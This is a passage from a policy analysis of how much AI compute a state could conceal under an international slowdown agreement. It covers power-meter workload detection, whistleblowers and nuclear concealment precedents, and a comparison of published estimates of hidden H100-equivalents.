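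In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of a chip's capacity and leaves 58 percent free. Hidden work in an 8-bit format runs twice as fast as declared work in a 16-bit format. A meter alone might therefore miss up to 1.16 (2 × 0.58) times as much arithmetic as the chip could do if it spent all its time on declared work.

This limit is generous to the cheater because it uses the energy needed to multiply by zeros, which would train nothing, and sets every uncertain quantity to the value that helps the cheater most. When the researchers constructed an actual schedule of work, it still hid at least 41% of capacity.

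The limit falls sharply if inspectors can do more than read a meter. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include the right to rerun declared work at the chip's observed settings, it drops to 0.059. This is a share of peak capacity, so it is not directly comparable to Dean and Larsen's 6 percent. Ordinary training reaches only about 40 percent of peak, so hidden operations equal to 5.9 percent of peak would match the normal training output of about 15 percent of the chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which inspectors would have to establish separately.

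### Recognising training from its electric current

A meter may be more useful for showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Two groups tried this in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on a chip's current draw, and it identified training with 97 percent accuracy in model families it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chip's own sensors. Detection fell as low as 43 percent for some disguised training that the classifiers had not learned to recognise, although Gargiulo and Kulp's second test raised their figure to at least 98 percent.

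*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that is trained only on declared work and flags everything else. On one Nvidia H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of purely declared work.

At that rate, a million chips would set off more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could also look for groups of chips that raise alarms together. An alarm means only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be an ordinary scientific calculation or a mistake. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

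The detector also depends on a recording that contains all the declared work and nothing else. If a declared task is missing, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the detector to classify training as normal, without any warning to inspectors that it has stopped working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then test the detector with their own training runs. The experiment was also far from treaty conditions. It used one chip, a model of only 168 million weights, and disguises that nobody had tuned to defeat the detector.

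A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for the regular rhythm of training steps in a data centre's total load. They tested the method on simulated power traces, so its performance in a real building is unknown.

### Are scattered chip-hours worth as much as a cluster?

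Unexplained chip-hours equivalent to 60,000 H100e may be much less useful than a dedicated cluster of that size. The hours might come from short gaps between declared jobs, or from a small share of every chip's time. A large training run needs many chips at once for weeks, and a hidden one would have to stop whenever declared work needed the chips. If scattered hours were only a quarter as useful as dedicated ones, the 60,000 H100e would be equivalent to a dedicated cluster of 15,000.

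Large jobs are also the easiest to check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start by auditing the purpose of the jobs that use the most compute. A state could respond by splitting a forbidden run into many small jobs, but Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this.

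Some work would lose little from being scattered, including small experiments and the many practice attempts that developers now use to improve a trained model, because these can run separately. Chips in a declared data centre also have fast links between them, which chips spread across twenty secret buildings would lack. Scattering therefore probably makes hidden compute much less useful for one big training run, but only slightly less useful for research made up of many short jobs.

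Inspectors could avoid much of the accounting by having the owner switch off chips it doesn't need and then sealing them. A chip without power can't compute, and a seal or a meter on its supply would show if someone reconnected it. Leaving the chip on but idle is much less safe. Kimpson and colleagues' measurements imply that a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to about a quarter of an idle A100's capacity, because the chip's idle power varies so much. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of a company's compute is idle. Much of that could be sealed, but some of it is spares the company needs at short notice.

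Sealing chips also reduces the total to which the audit error applies. If a state sealed 800,000 of its 1 million H100e, a 6 percent error on the remaining 200,000 would amount to 12,000. But the state might refuse, because it would give up the use of four-fifths of its compute.

### Readiness at the end of 2026

Owners could start logging their jobs and listing their chips now, because this mostly requires software and record-keeping. The tools a rival state would need to trust those records are less advanced. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected a state could probably get around the devices in and beside the chips until researchers made substantial progress. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the classifiers' "adversarial robustness" as undemonstrated. Tests on disguised training have since begun to fill that gap, but only on a small scale.

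Other parts of the system are at a similar stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes equipment that owners could add to existing data centres, in principle using off-the-shelf components. The design relies on guards, access controls and inspections to make sure the devices are wired correctly.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a response came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on AI development. The proofs could show that declared work is genuine, but not what else the chips had done, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

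Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to develop first. Verifying that a data centre only runs approved models is easier than verifying that a training run stays within agreed limits. The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for slowing AI development, would start with the easier task. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort into that task, because being able to verify training would allow some AI development to continue under an agreement.

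David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen later, once better tools were available. The published tests support this view. Until the extra measures in Dean and Larsen's audit exist and have survived serious attempts to defeat them, a government that left its rival's declared chips running should allow for an error well above 6 percent.

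## How many people would have to keep the secret, and for how long?

A state needs people to install hidden chips, keep them running and train a model on them, and any of those people could tell a foreign government. A state that only stored undeclared chips could manage with far fewer people, just a few warehouse staff and the officials who falsified the records. In 2005, the US National Academies similarly judged that keeping hidden nuclear stocks takes few people and that human sources are the surest way to find them.

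### Who a covert project needs

| Group | Rough number | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100–1,250 | That the project is training a forbidden model |
| Data-centre technicians | 50 | That undeclared AI chips are running |
| Guards | 50 | That the site is secret |
| Procurement staff | A few dozen | That equipment is going somewhere unrecorded |
| Builders | 1,000 or more | What the building looks like |

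Only the first row is based on published counts. The others are illustrative figures for one site of 100,000 H100e with ten technicians and ten guards always on duty. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800. If the state split the project among twenty sites with three guards on duty at each, it would need 300 guards.

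To estimate how many researchers a covert project would need, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers define "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out Microsoft, which managed the infrastructure. But a covert project could do without many of these people, since it would not be preparing a product for the public. GPT-4 had 85 core contributors and Llama 3 had 222, so one or two hundred researchers might be enough for a model of that generation.

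MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly believed to be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

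The figures of 5,000 and 70,000 are rough counts of groups that inspectors could identify. The estimate of "hundreds" is much less firm because it is based on what people in the field believe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier development. The figure matters a lot because inspectors could interview 500 people twice a year but could not follow 70,000 closely. A government could also avoid the best-known experts and train new graduates, though this would probably slow its project.

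### What each of them could reveal

Whistleblowers can reveal the most. A technician can give inspectors an address, and a researcher can explain what the chips there are doing. Scher proposes rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet staff regularly in person, so that a government could not easily suppress reports. This would work best at declared sites, because staff at a secret site would have no such meetings and would have to contact inspectors themselves.

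Interviews can expose a secret even when nobody intends to reveal it, because people's accounts may conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. But staff can rehearse a consistent story, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. Even at that accuracy, screening 5,000 honest researchers would wrongly flag about 100. Scher would fund research on better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

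Foreign intelligence services can also recruit spies inside the project. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes that many potential sources are conflicted about their work on AI, and that some would care more about its dangers than about geopolitics. But AI can help the government catch them by searching years of camera footage for signs that an official met a foreign agent, which used to take too much labour. It also makes false reports easier to invent. Even without AI, American agencies relied on an informant before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile biological-weapons laboratories.

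Researchers can give a secret project away by disappearing from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. An agreement that banned frontier AI research would make this clue much weaker, because thousands of people would stop publishing at once for an innocent reason. Inspectors would have to track where those people went to work. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, which would leave many experts available to a secret employer. Police could make these experts wary of secret work by running sting operations with fake job offers.

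### How long secret weapons programmes lasted

Large secrets leak, but often too late to stop the project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most of them did not know what they were making, and the American public learned of the project only in August 1945. By then, Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside it had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. A treaty partner, like the Soviet Union then, would have an intelligence service and a strong reason to look for a secret project.

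The closest precedent for cheating on an AI agreement is cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while the treaty barred them from acquiring any. Four of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) built secret facilities that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to notice. The table covers the best-known sites in three of those states, as well as Israel's reactor at Dimona, which predates the treaty.

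| Site or programme | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | 2–3 years | US intelligence |
| Enrichment programme, Iraq | about 1982 | 1991 | about 9 years | Defeat in the Gulf War, then inspections |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | 2002 | about 2 years | An Iranian opposition group |
| Reactor in eastern Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Israeli intelligence, then an air strike |
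| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2–3 years | Western intelligence |

The starting dates are approximate, and the exposure dates are mostly when the public found out. Some governments knew earlier. American, British and French intelligence had been watching Fordow for some time before their leaders announced its existence. The sites were also only parts of longer efforts. Iran, for example, had begun work on enrichment in 1985, so it hid that programme for about 17 years.

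Routine inspections exposed none of the five. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting. Syria gave its reactor building a false exterior that resembled an old Byzantine fortress, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*. Israel bombed the building several years before the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor. In North Korea, however, inspectors found on their first visits that the state had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

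Finding a site late can be almost as bad as missing it. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that Dimona might not have survived if the United States had discovered it even a year earlier, when pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers could still have ended it. A covert AI project is similarly vulnerable while it collects chips and prepares buildings. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, and a large training run takes only a few more months. A state that could keep a site secret for three years, as Iraq and Syria did, might therefore finish at least one run.

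Iraq's case also gives a rough idea of how rarely individuals talk in a police state. If an average of 3,000 people worked on the programme for nine years, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of giving it away, the chance of exposure would have been 93 percent. At that rate, an AI project with 400 people would face about a 4 percent chance of exposure each year. At one in a thousand, the annual chance would be 33 percent, and the difference matters even more as the risk builds up over several years. Iraq is an extreme case, and a treaty that rewarded informants should raise the rate, but nobody has measured it for a secret AI project.

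### The programmes nobody found

The table includes only programmes that somebody discovered, so it probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Intelligence services have not been confident that they would find everything. After the interim nuclear deal with Iran, Ynet reported on a three-year Pentagon study which concluded that American abilities to detect secret nuclear work were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist".

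Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require other states to know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a forbidden model for research, cyberattacks or military planning without revealing that it existed.

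The sample is also biased in the other direction. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes hiding as a strategy for states that expect to get past detection. States that expected to be caught may never have tried, and a list of exposed programmes leaves out these successes for verification. Inspections have also become stronger. After 1991 the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit nearly any location in a state. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret plant to make nuclear fuel or bomb material under these rules. But few states are known to have sought nuclear weapons while subject to the rules, so the rules remain nearly untested.

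### What is different about AI

A closed society can keep a secret more easily because it can watch its staff, restrict their travel and punish their families. Alhurra's *How Mossad’s ‘Foreign Legion’ Breached Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes the execution of Roozbeh Vadi, an Iranian nuclear scientist. In a televised confession, which may have been forced, Vadi admitted sending Israel information about Natanz and Fordow. If the confession was true, the threat of execution did not stop him from talking, though it may have stopped others. A democracy would find such methods harder to use, and its press and courts would give whistleblowers more ways to be heard.

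A state can also divide the work so that few people understand all of it. Iran planned something like this in 2003, according to documents that Israel later seized from Iran's nuclear archive. Mosaic's *How Iran has been hiding its nuclear programs* (2018) reports that the documents show officials deciding how to disperse weapons work to hide it from inspectors and foreign intelligence. In an AI project, builders could believe they were working on a military command centre, and technicians could believe the chips were for weather forecasting.

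An AI treaty would make this kind of cover less useful. MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would apply whatever the chips were doing, so a technician who saw a hall full of them outside a monitored facility could recognise and report a violation without understanding the model. Ordinary staff would know about the limit if governments publicised it. Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly tell their officials to report violations, including those ordered by a superior.

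Some staff might share the fears that led to the agreement. An engineer who thought a secret model could escape human control would have a personal reason to report it, which few of Iraq's nuclear scientists had. But the government would choose staff to avoid such people. It could also tell staff that the other side was cheating, and those who feared dangerous AI might then see the project as a necessary defence.

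Witnesses matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons because the physical evidence doesn't last. IAEA inspectors have found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. AI chips leave no comparable residue. If a state moved its chips before a challenge inspection, inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply, and would need somebody to tell them what had been there.

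### Research with fewer researchers

Technology has made secret projects smaller before. The wartime uranium-enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the physicist Scott Kemp as writing that, by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

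AI may do the same for AI research. According to Scher, the leading AI companies were trying in mid-2026 to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, but people were still important to it. Scher expects AI's share of the work to grow substantially within several years, and thinks AI systems will probably do much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project could then need far fewer researchers than the teams behind GPT-4 or Llama 3. Baker and colleagues point out that it might still need people to lead it and oversee the AI systems.

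Using agents takes chips away from training, but probably not many. Suppose each researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day. If an hour on an H100 costs $3, that would keep about 33 chips running continuously. A team of 100 would use about 3,300 H100e, or about 3% of a hidden stock of 100,000.

The project would also need a capable model to do the work. Scher doubts that AI companies' security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. A state with leading AI companies of its own could copy theirs. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

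Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will still need compute but few human experts. Interviews with known researchers would then reveal much less. Inspectors would have to rely more on the people who buy, install, repair and guard the chips, because research agents don't replace them. Suppose each person on a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. If automation cut the staff from 400 to 150, the annual chance of exposure would fall from 33 percent to 14 percent. Most of the remaining staff would be technicians, guards and buyers, so a whistleblower programme aimed mainly at AI researchers would miss them.

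## How large are the combined estimates, and why do they differ?

A government negotiating an agreement needs a single figure for how much compute the other side could hide, given the limits set by chip supply, buildings, networks, declared data centres and staff. Few people have published one. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e in early 2029. A researcher at MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

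### The AI 2040 estimate

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In his summary, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Any chips that China kept out of this process would be its hidden stock.

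The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is an 80 percent interval for that stock when the deal begins. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China's diversion counts as successful if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, four times the rough figure for late 2026, which gives the range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median is 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent of the world stock. That is exactly the midpoint of the range, which is slightly odd because estimates this uncertain usually have a long upper tail and a median nearer the lower end. One possible explanation is that the median refers to a later date. If the world stock doubled again by early 2030, 1.5 million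 would be just under 0.4 percent of it.

One of the plan's authors has pointed out that the 1.5 million does not account for later detection. The group deals with that separately, so the estimate has two stages:

hidden stock at the start = share diverted without clear evidence × world stock

chance of success = chance of staying undetected × chance of fast enough progress with that stock

For the second line, the AI Futures Project gives a figure of less than 10 percent in its scenario. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median but well inside the interval. The AI Futures Project thinks other governments would very likely detect a project of that size, though it is less sure of this than of other parts of the plan.

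Alexander reports the first line differently, as an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is close to a bad case rather than a typical one. The untracked share could still be higher, because if the group considered values above and below its interval equally likely, there would be a one-in-ten chance that more than 1.4 percent of chips go untracked.

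Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent to China's own chips, whereas the group's own interval is a share of the world total. If China held a tenth of the world's 200 million H100e, 1.5 percent of its chips would be 300,000, while 1.5 percent of the world's chips would be 3 million.

### Is the interval plausible?

Outside researchers could name the owners of about 78 percent of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. To reach 98.5 percent, governments would have to cut the untraced share from about 22 percent to 1.5 percent. Alexander expects them to do this with customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which outsiders can't see. Those records should work well for chips that a large company bought openly, but less well for chips that went through a front company, because the seller knows only its own customer.

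Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, give a similar figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare. If that is right, an honest state could complete its declaration fairly easily, but a dishonest state could still leave a large data centre off its list and try to disguise it.

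In the scenario, the world stock roughly doubles each year, so about 100 million H100e would be less than a year old when the deal began. If China received a tenth of those, diverting 1.5 million would take 15 percent of its new chips for that year. Diverting the amounts at the low and high ends of the interval would take 2 and 28 percent. Hiding 2 percent looks easy, given how uncertain the public totals are. Foreign analysts would be very unlikely to miss a gap of more than a quarter, although they might not be able to prove where the chips had gone.

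Starting earlier would give China only a limited advantage. If it diverted the same share of its new chips every year, a two-year head start would yield 50% more than a one-year head start, and no head start could yield more than twice as much as one year.

The smuggling record suggests that the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, or about 2.4 percent of the world stock at the end of that year. That share is larger than the interval's upper end for a year of diversion by a government. Smuggling is an imperfect guide to diversion under an agreement, but the comparison shows how much the interval depends on the United States carrying out the plan well.

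In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, the group reports that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis.

### A guess and a limit on searching

MIRI's figure comes from a post about whether countries would cheat on its proposed agreement. The post's author expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing chips, and effectively all new ones once monitoring is in place. The author writes that "nobody knows" how many chips inspectors would miss, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

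The guess includes chips hidden before the agreement and collections of other hardware, such as gaming processors that a state bought in bulk and modified for AI, though the author thinks inspectors would be quite likely to notice this. The range is not based on a calculation, and its upper end is fifty times its lower end. The author thinks the number is probably too low to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict.

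MIRI also expects the number to fall over time, because chips fail and inspectors keep looking. It knew of no good estimates of how quickly chips fail, but if between a sixth and a third of them failed each year, 500,000 hidden H100e would shrink to between 150,000 and 290,000 in three years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that the number could also fall because officials who know the secret retire and their successors may talk, owners may be tempted to sell chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies accumulate evidence.

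Koopmanschap and Barten started from what inspectors could find. They judge that hiding a facility of 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Their range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e therefore isn't a forecast of what a state would hide, and they give it no probability. Their rough ceiling of a million H100e comes from the chips that researchers could not trace to an owner.

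They list active concealment among the weakest parts of their analysis. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Any of these could make hiding compute easier than their technical analysis suggests. But they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than open research can, which would make hiding harder.

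### The estimates on one scale

The table gives each estimate as a number of chips and as a share of the world stock. The AI 2040 shares are based on the scenario's stock of 200 million H100e in early 2029, and the other shares are based on the 20.2 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025.

| Estimate | What it refers to | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, 80 percent interval | Chips China diverts before the deal | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
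| AI 2040, median | The same | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| AI 2040, covert-project branch | The project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| MIRI | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, range | One concealed facility | 10,000–100,000 | 0.05–0.5% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, ceiling | Largest possible hidden cluster | about 1 million | 5% |

The geometric midpoint of MIRI's range is about 70,000 H100e, or 0.35 percent of the world's total. The AI 2040 median is about 21 times higher as a count but only about twice as high as a share. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the date, since AI 2040 describes a later world with ten times as many chips.

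The estimates agree partly by luck. MIRI gave a number of chips, not a percentage, and did not say which year's stock it referred to. Measured against the roughly 50 million H100e of late 2026, MIRI's range is 0.02 to 1 percent, and the gap between the two central figures widens to about fivefold. Ranges this wide would also often overlap even if the views behind them were very different.

It may be more useful to compare the estimates at the same date. If a deal were made at the end of 2026, China would have a smaller stock of compute, and the AI 2040 shares would come to between 50,000 and 700,000 H100e, with 375,000 at the median share. That is much closer to MIRI's range.

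### Should the hidden amount grow with the world stock?

A share is a better guide than a count if the accuracy of chip records is what limits how many chips a state can hide. Errors in sales figures, factory yields and customer lists tend to grow with the number of chips, so a stock ten times larger would leave room to hide roughly ten times as many.

If the limit is the size of a building that can escape notice, the amount of hidden compute depends instead on how many megawatts the building can use. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are for chips with the H100's energy efficiency. Chips sold five years later would do about ten times as much work for the same electricity, so a building that could hide 100,000 H100e could then hide about a million.

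The AI 2040 median looks much less extreme in megawatts. With chips ten times as efficient as the H100, 1.5 million H100e would draw about 150 to 300 megawatts. The top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, 100,000 H100s, would draw 100 to 200 megawatts. China might need more power because its domestically made chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

If the limit is the number of people a state can keep quiet, neither a share nor a megawatt figure expresses it well. The number of guards a site needs doesn't depend on how fast its chips are, and the number of researchers depends on the project's ambitions. A state that could keep 400 people quiet in 2026 could do so about as well in 2029, when each of them would be working with far more compute.

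If MIRI's range grows with the world stock, it would be about 100,000 to 5 million H100e by early 2029. If Koopmanschap and Barten's range grows with chip efficiency, it would be about 100,000 to 1 million H100e for a single facility by the same date. All three estimates would then overlap between 200,000 and 1 million. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from 2026, neither range would grow, and the original counts would be the better guide.

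### Differences of definition

The AI 2040 interval covers chips that one state diverts on purpose. MIRI's guess covers all chips that escape monitoring, which might include chips in other countries or chips whose owners simply failed to register them. This broader definition should make MIRI's figure larger. It is smaller even as a share of the stock, at least in the middle of the range, so the two estimates must also rest on different assumptions about how well inspectors will do.

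Koopmanschap and Barten's range is for one facility. A state could have several, or keep some of its chips switched off in warehouses, so their 100,000 doesn't contradict a hidden total of 1.5 million. But spreading chips across more buildings makes it more likely that at least one will be found. With the newer chips, a 10-megawatt building could hold 50,000 to 100,000 H100e, so 1.5 million would fill 15 to 30 buildings. If each building had a 95 percent chance of staying hidden for a year, independently of the others, the chance that they would all stay hidden would be 46 percent with 15 buildings and 21 percent with 30.

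The estimates also differ because they use different standards of proof. The AI Futures Project counts a chip as hidden until there is unambiguous evidence against China, even if there is considerable suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten ask what inspectors could exclude with full confidence. This is a demanding test, because inspectors might be unable to rule out a facility that they would very likely find. MIRI uses the simplest standard, which is whether a chip is monitored.

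Only the AI Futures Project specifies which state is hiding the chips, and its choice of China affects the result. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total is about 1 to 14 percent of China's. ChinaTalk also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would raise China's share of the world total to about 14 percent, but a government can't easily hide chips in another country's data centre.

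The same calculation for the United States gives a much larger number. If the United States still had 72 percent of the world's compute and could hide 1 to 14 percent of its chips, its hidden stock in early 2029 would be between 1.4 million and 20 million H100e. The upper figure is hard to believe because publicly listed companies own so many of those chips. Still, Chinese negotiators would have reason to want their own estimate of the hidden US stock, since an agreement that satisfied Washington about China's stock might leave Beijing facing a larger one in the United States.

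### How hard would governments look?

MIRI's guess assumes governments that fear superhuman AI enough to accept invasive inspections. Its author imagines leaders who would spend billions of dollars on better verification if the first measures were inadequate, and who would threaten to destroy AI infrastructure that another country refused to open to inspectors. The author calls this "verification at gunpoint". In such a world, a state that could not explain a gap in its records would be in serious trouble even without proof of a violation.

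The AI Futures Project assumes less fear and more rivalry. Its plan is supposed to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. But Alexander says the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. The group's interval therefore doesn't cover cases where the administration is distracted, the inspectorate is underfunded or the deal takes effect before the customer records are ready. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring declared data centres is one to two years away.

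Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the parties carry out chip tracking and monitoring successfully, and ask what searching for hidden sites could add. This makes their analysis optimistic about the supply chain and pessimistic about the search. They make no assumption about political will.

These assumptions probably explain more of the remaining disagreement than any technical point. An estimate near or above the upper end of the AI 2040 interval makes sense if governments behave as they did over chip smuggling, while one below the middle of MIRI's range is reasonable if they treat a missing chip as they would treat missing plutonium. No agreement is in force, so we can't check which expectation is closer, and informed judgement can be badly wrong, as it was in the 2023 forecast of chip smuggling.

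Political will could also affect whether a state tries to hide compute. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if the United States and China were frightened enough to dismantle their chip industries, neither would want a covert project, and it is hard to see who else could hide 100,000 chips. Someone replied that each government might still gain an advantage from a more powerful AI than the treaty allowed, however low the limit. On the group's blog, a third reader objected that China might come out ahead even if its covert project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime. None of these arguments changes the AI 2040 estimate of how much a determined state could hide, since it already assumes a competent attempt.

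### Detection over several years

The AI 2040 median is for the first day of the deal, and a project needs its chips for years. Even modest yearly chances of detection add up quickly. Suppose that in any one year chip records have a 10 percent chance of exposing a project, electricity and heat 15 percent, construction 20 percent and people 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

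chance of surviving one year = 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.55

chance of surviving three years = 0.55³ = 0.17

This assumes that the four channels are independent. The table shows how the result changes if that or another assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Survives one year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels, same chances every year | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Construction ends after the first year | 0.55 | 0.26 |
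| The other channels expose only projects that construction exposes anyway | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Half of projects are well hidden (0.9 a year), half badly hidden (0.2) | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The chance of surviving for three years varies threefold, from 0.17 to 0.51, without any change in how well a single channel works. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, because a government that has found a good hiding place keeps it, so its second year is safer than the average project's first. Nearly all the projects that survived three years would be well hidden, and inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of finding each of them in the fourth year.

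Chip failure gradually reduces a stock of 1.5 million H100e, whereas discovery usually threatens the whole project at once. If the chance of avoiding detection is 0.17, that is the chance that other governments would face a hidden project with most of its chips. It would be misleading to multiply 1.5 million by 0.17 and conclude that a state could expect to keep 255,000.

Few people have estimated the chance that a covert project would be discovered. The reader who doubted that either power would try one put the chance that espionage would uncover it at more than 70 percent, assuming the powers had already dismantled the chip supply chain. Over three years, that would correspond to about 33 percent a year, compared with 45 percent in the invented example. The AI Futures Project's estimate of less than 10 percent for overall success does not require a detection chance that high. If a project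 had to stay hidden for ten years, a 21 percent chance of detection each year would by itself reduce the chance of success to 10 percent, before allowing for the possibility that the project was too slow.

Years without a discovery should make other governments more confident that a rival has no covert project, but how much more depends on the same assumptions. Suppose they initially put the chance of a covert project at 30 percent. After three years without a discovery, their estimate should fall to 7 percent if such a project would have a 17 percent chance of staying hidden that long, but only to 18 percent if it would have a 51 percent chance.

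The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 it would be very confident that no covert project existed, because of reliable lie detectors and AI systems that could audit confidential records without revealing them. The group wants researchers to speed up work on both, provided they do it openly enough that no single government or company can capture the technology. One author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors are possible with the AI that the scenario allows. In the scenario, they appear in 2037. By then, at the failure rates used above, at least four-fifths of the chips that China diverted in 2028 would have stopped working.

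## What could a state do with the compute it hid?

A government with hidden chips could train a new model, run one it already had, or do AI research. How much it achieved would depend on how long it kept the chips secret and how good its training methods were.

### A year of training

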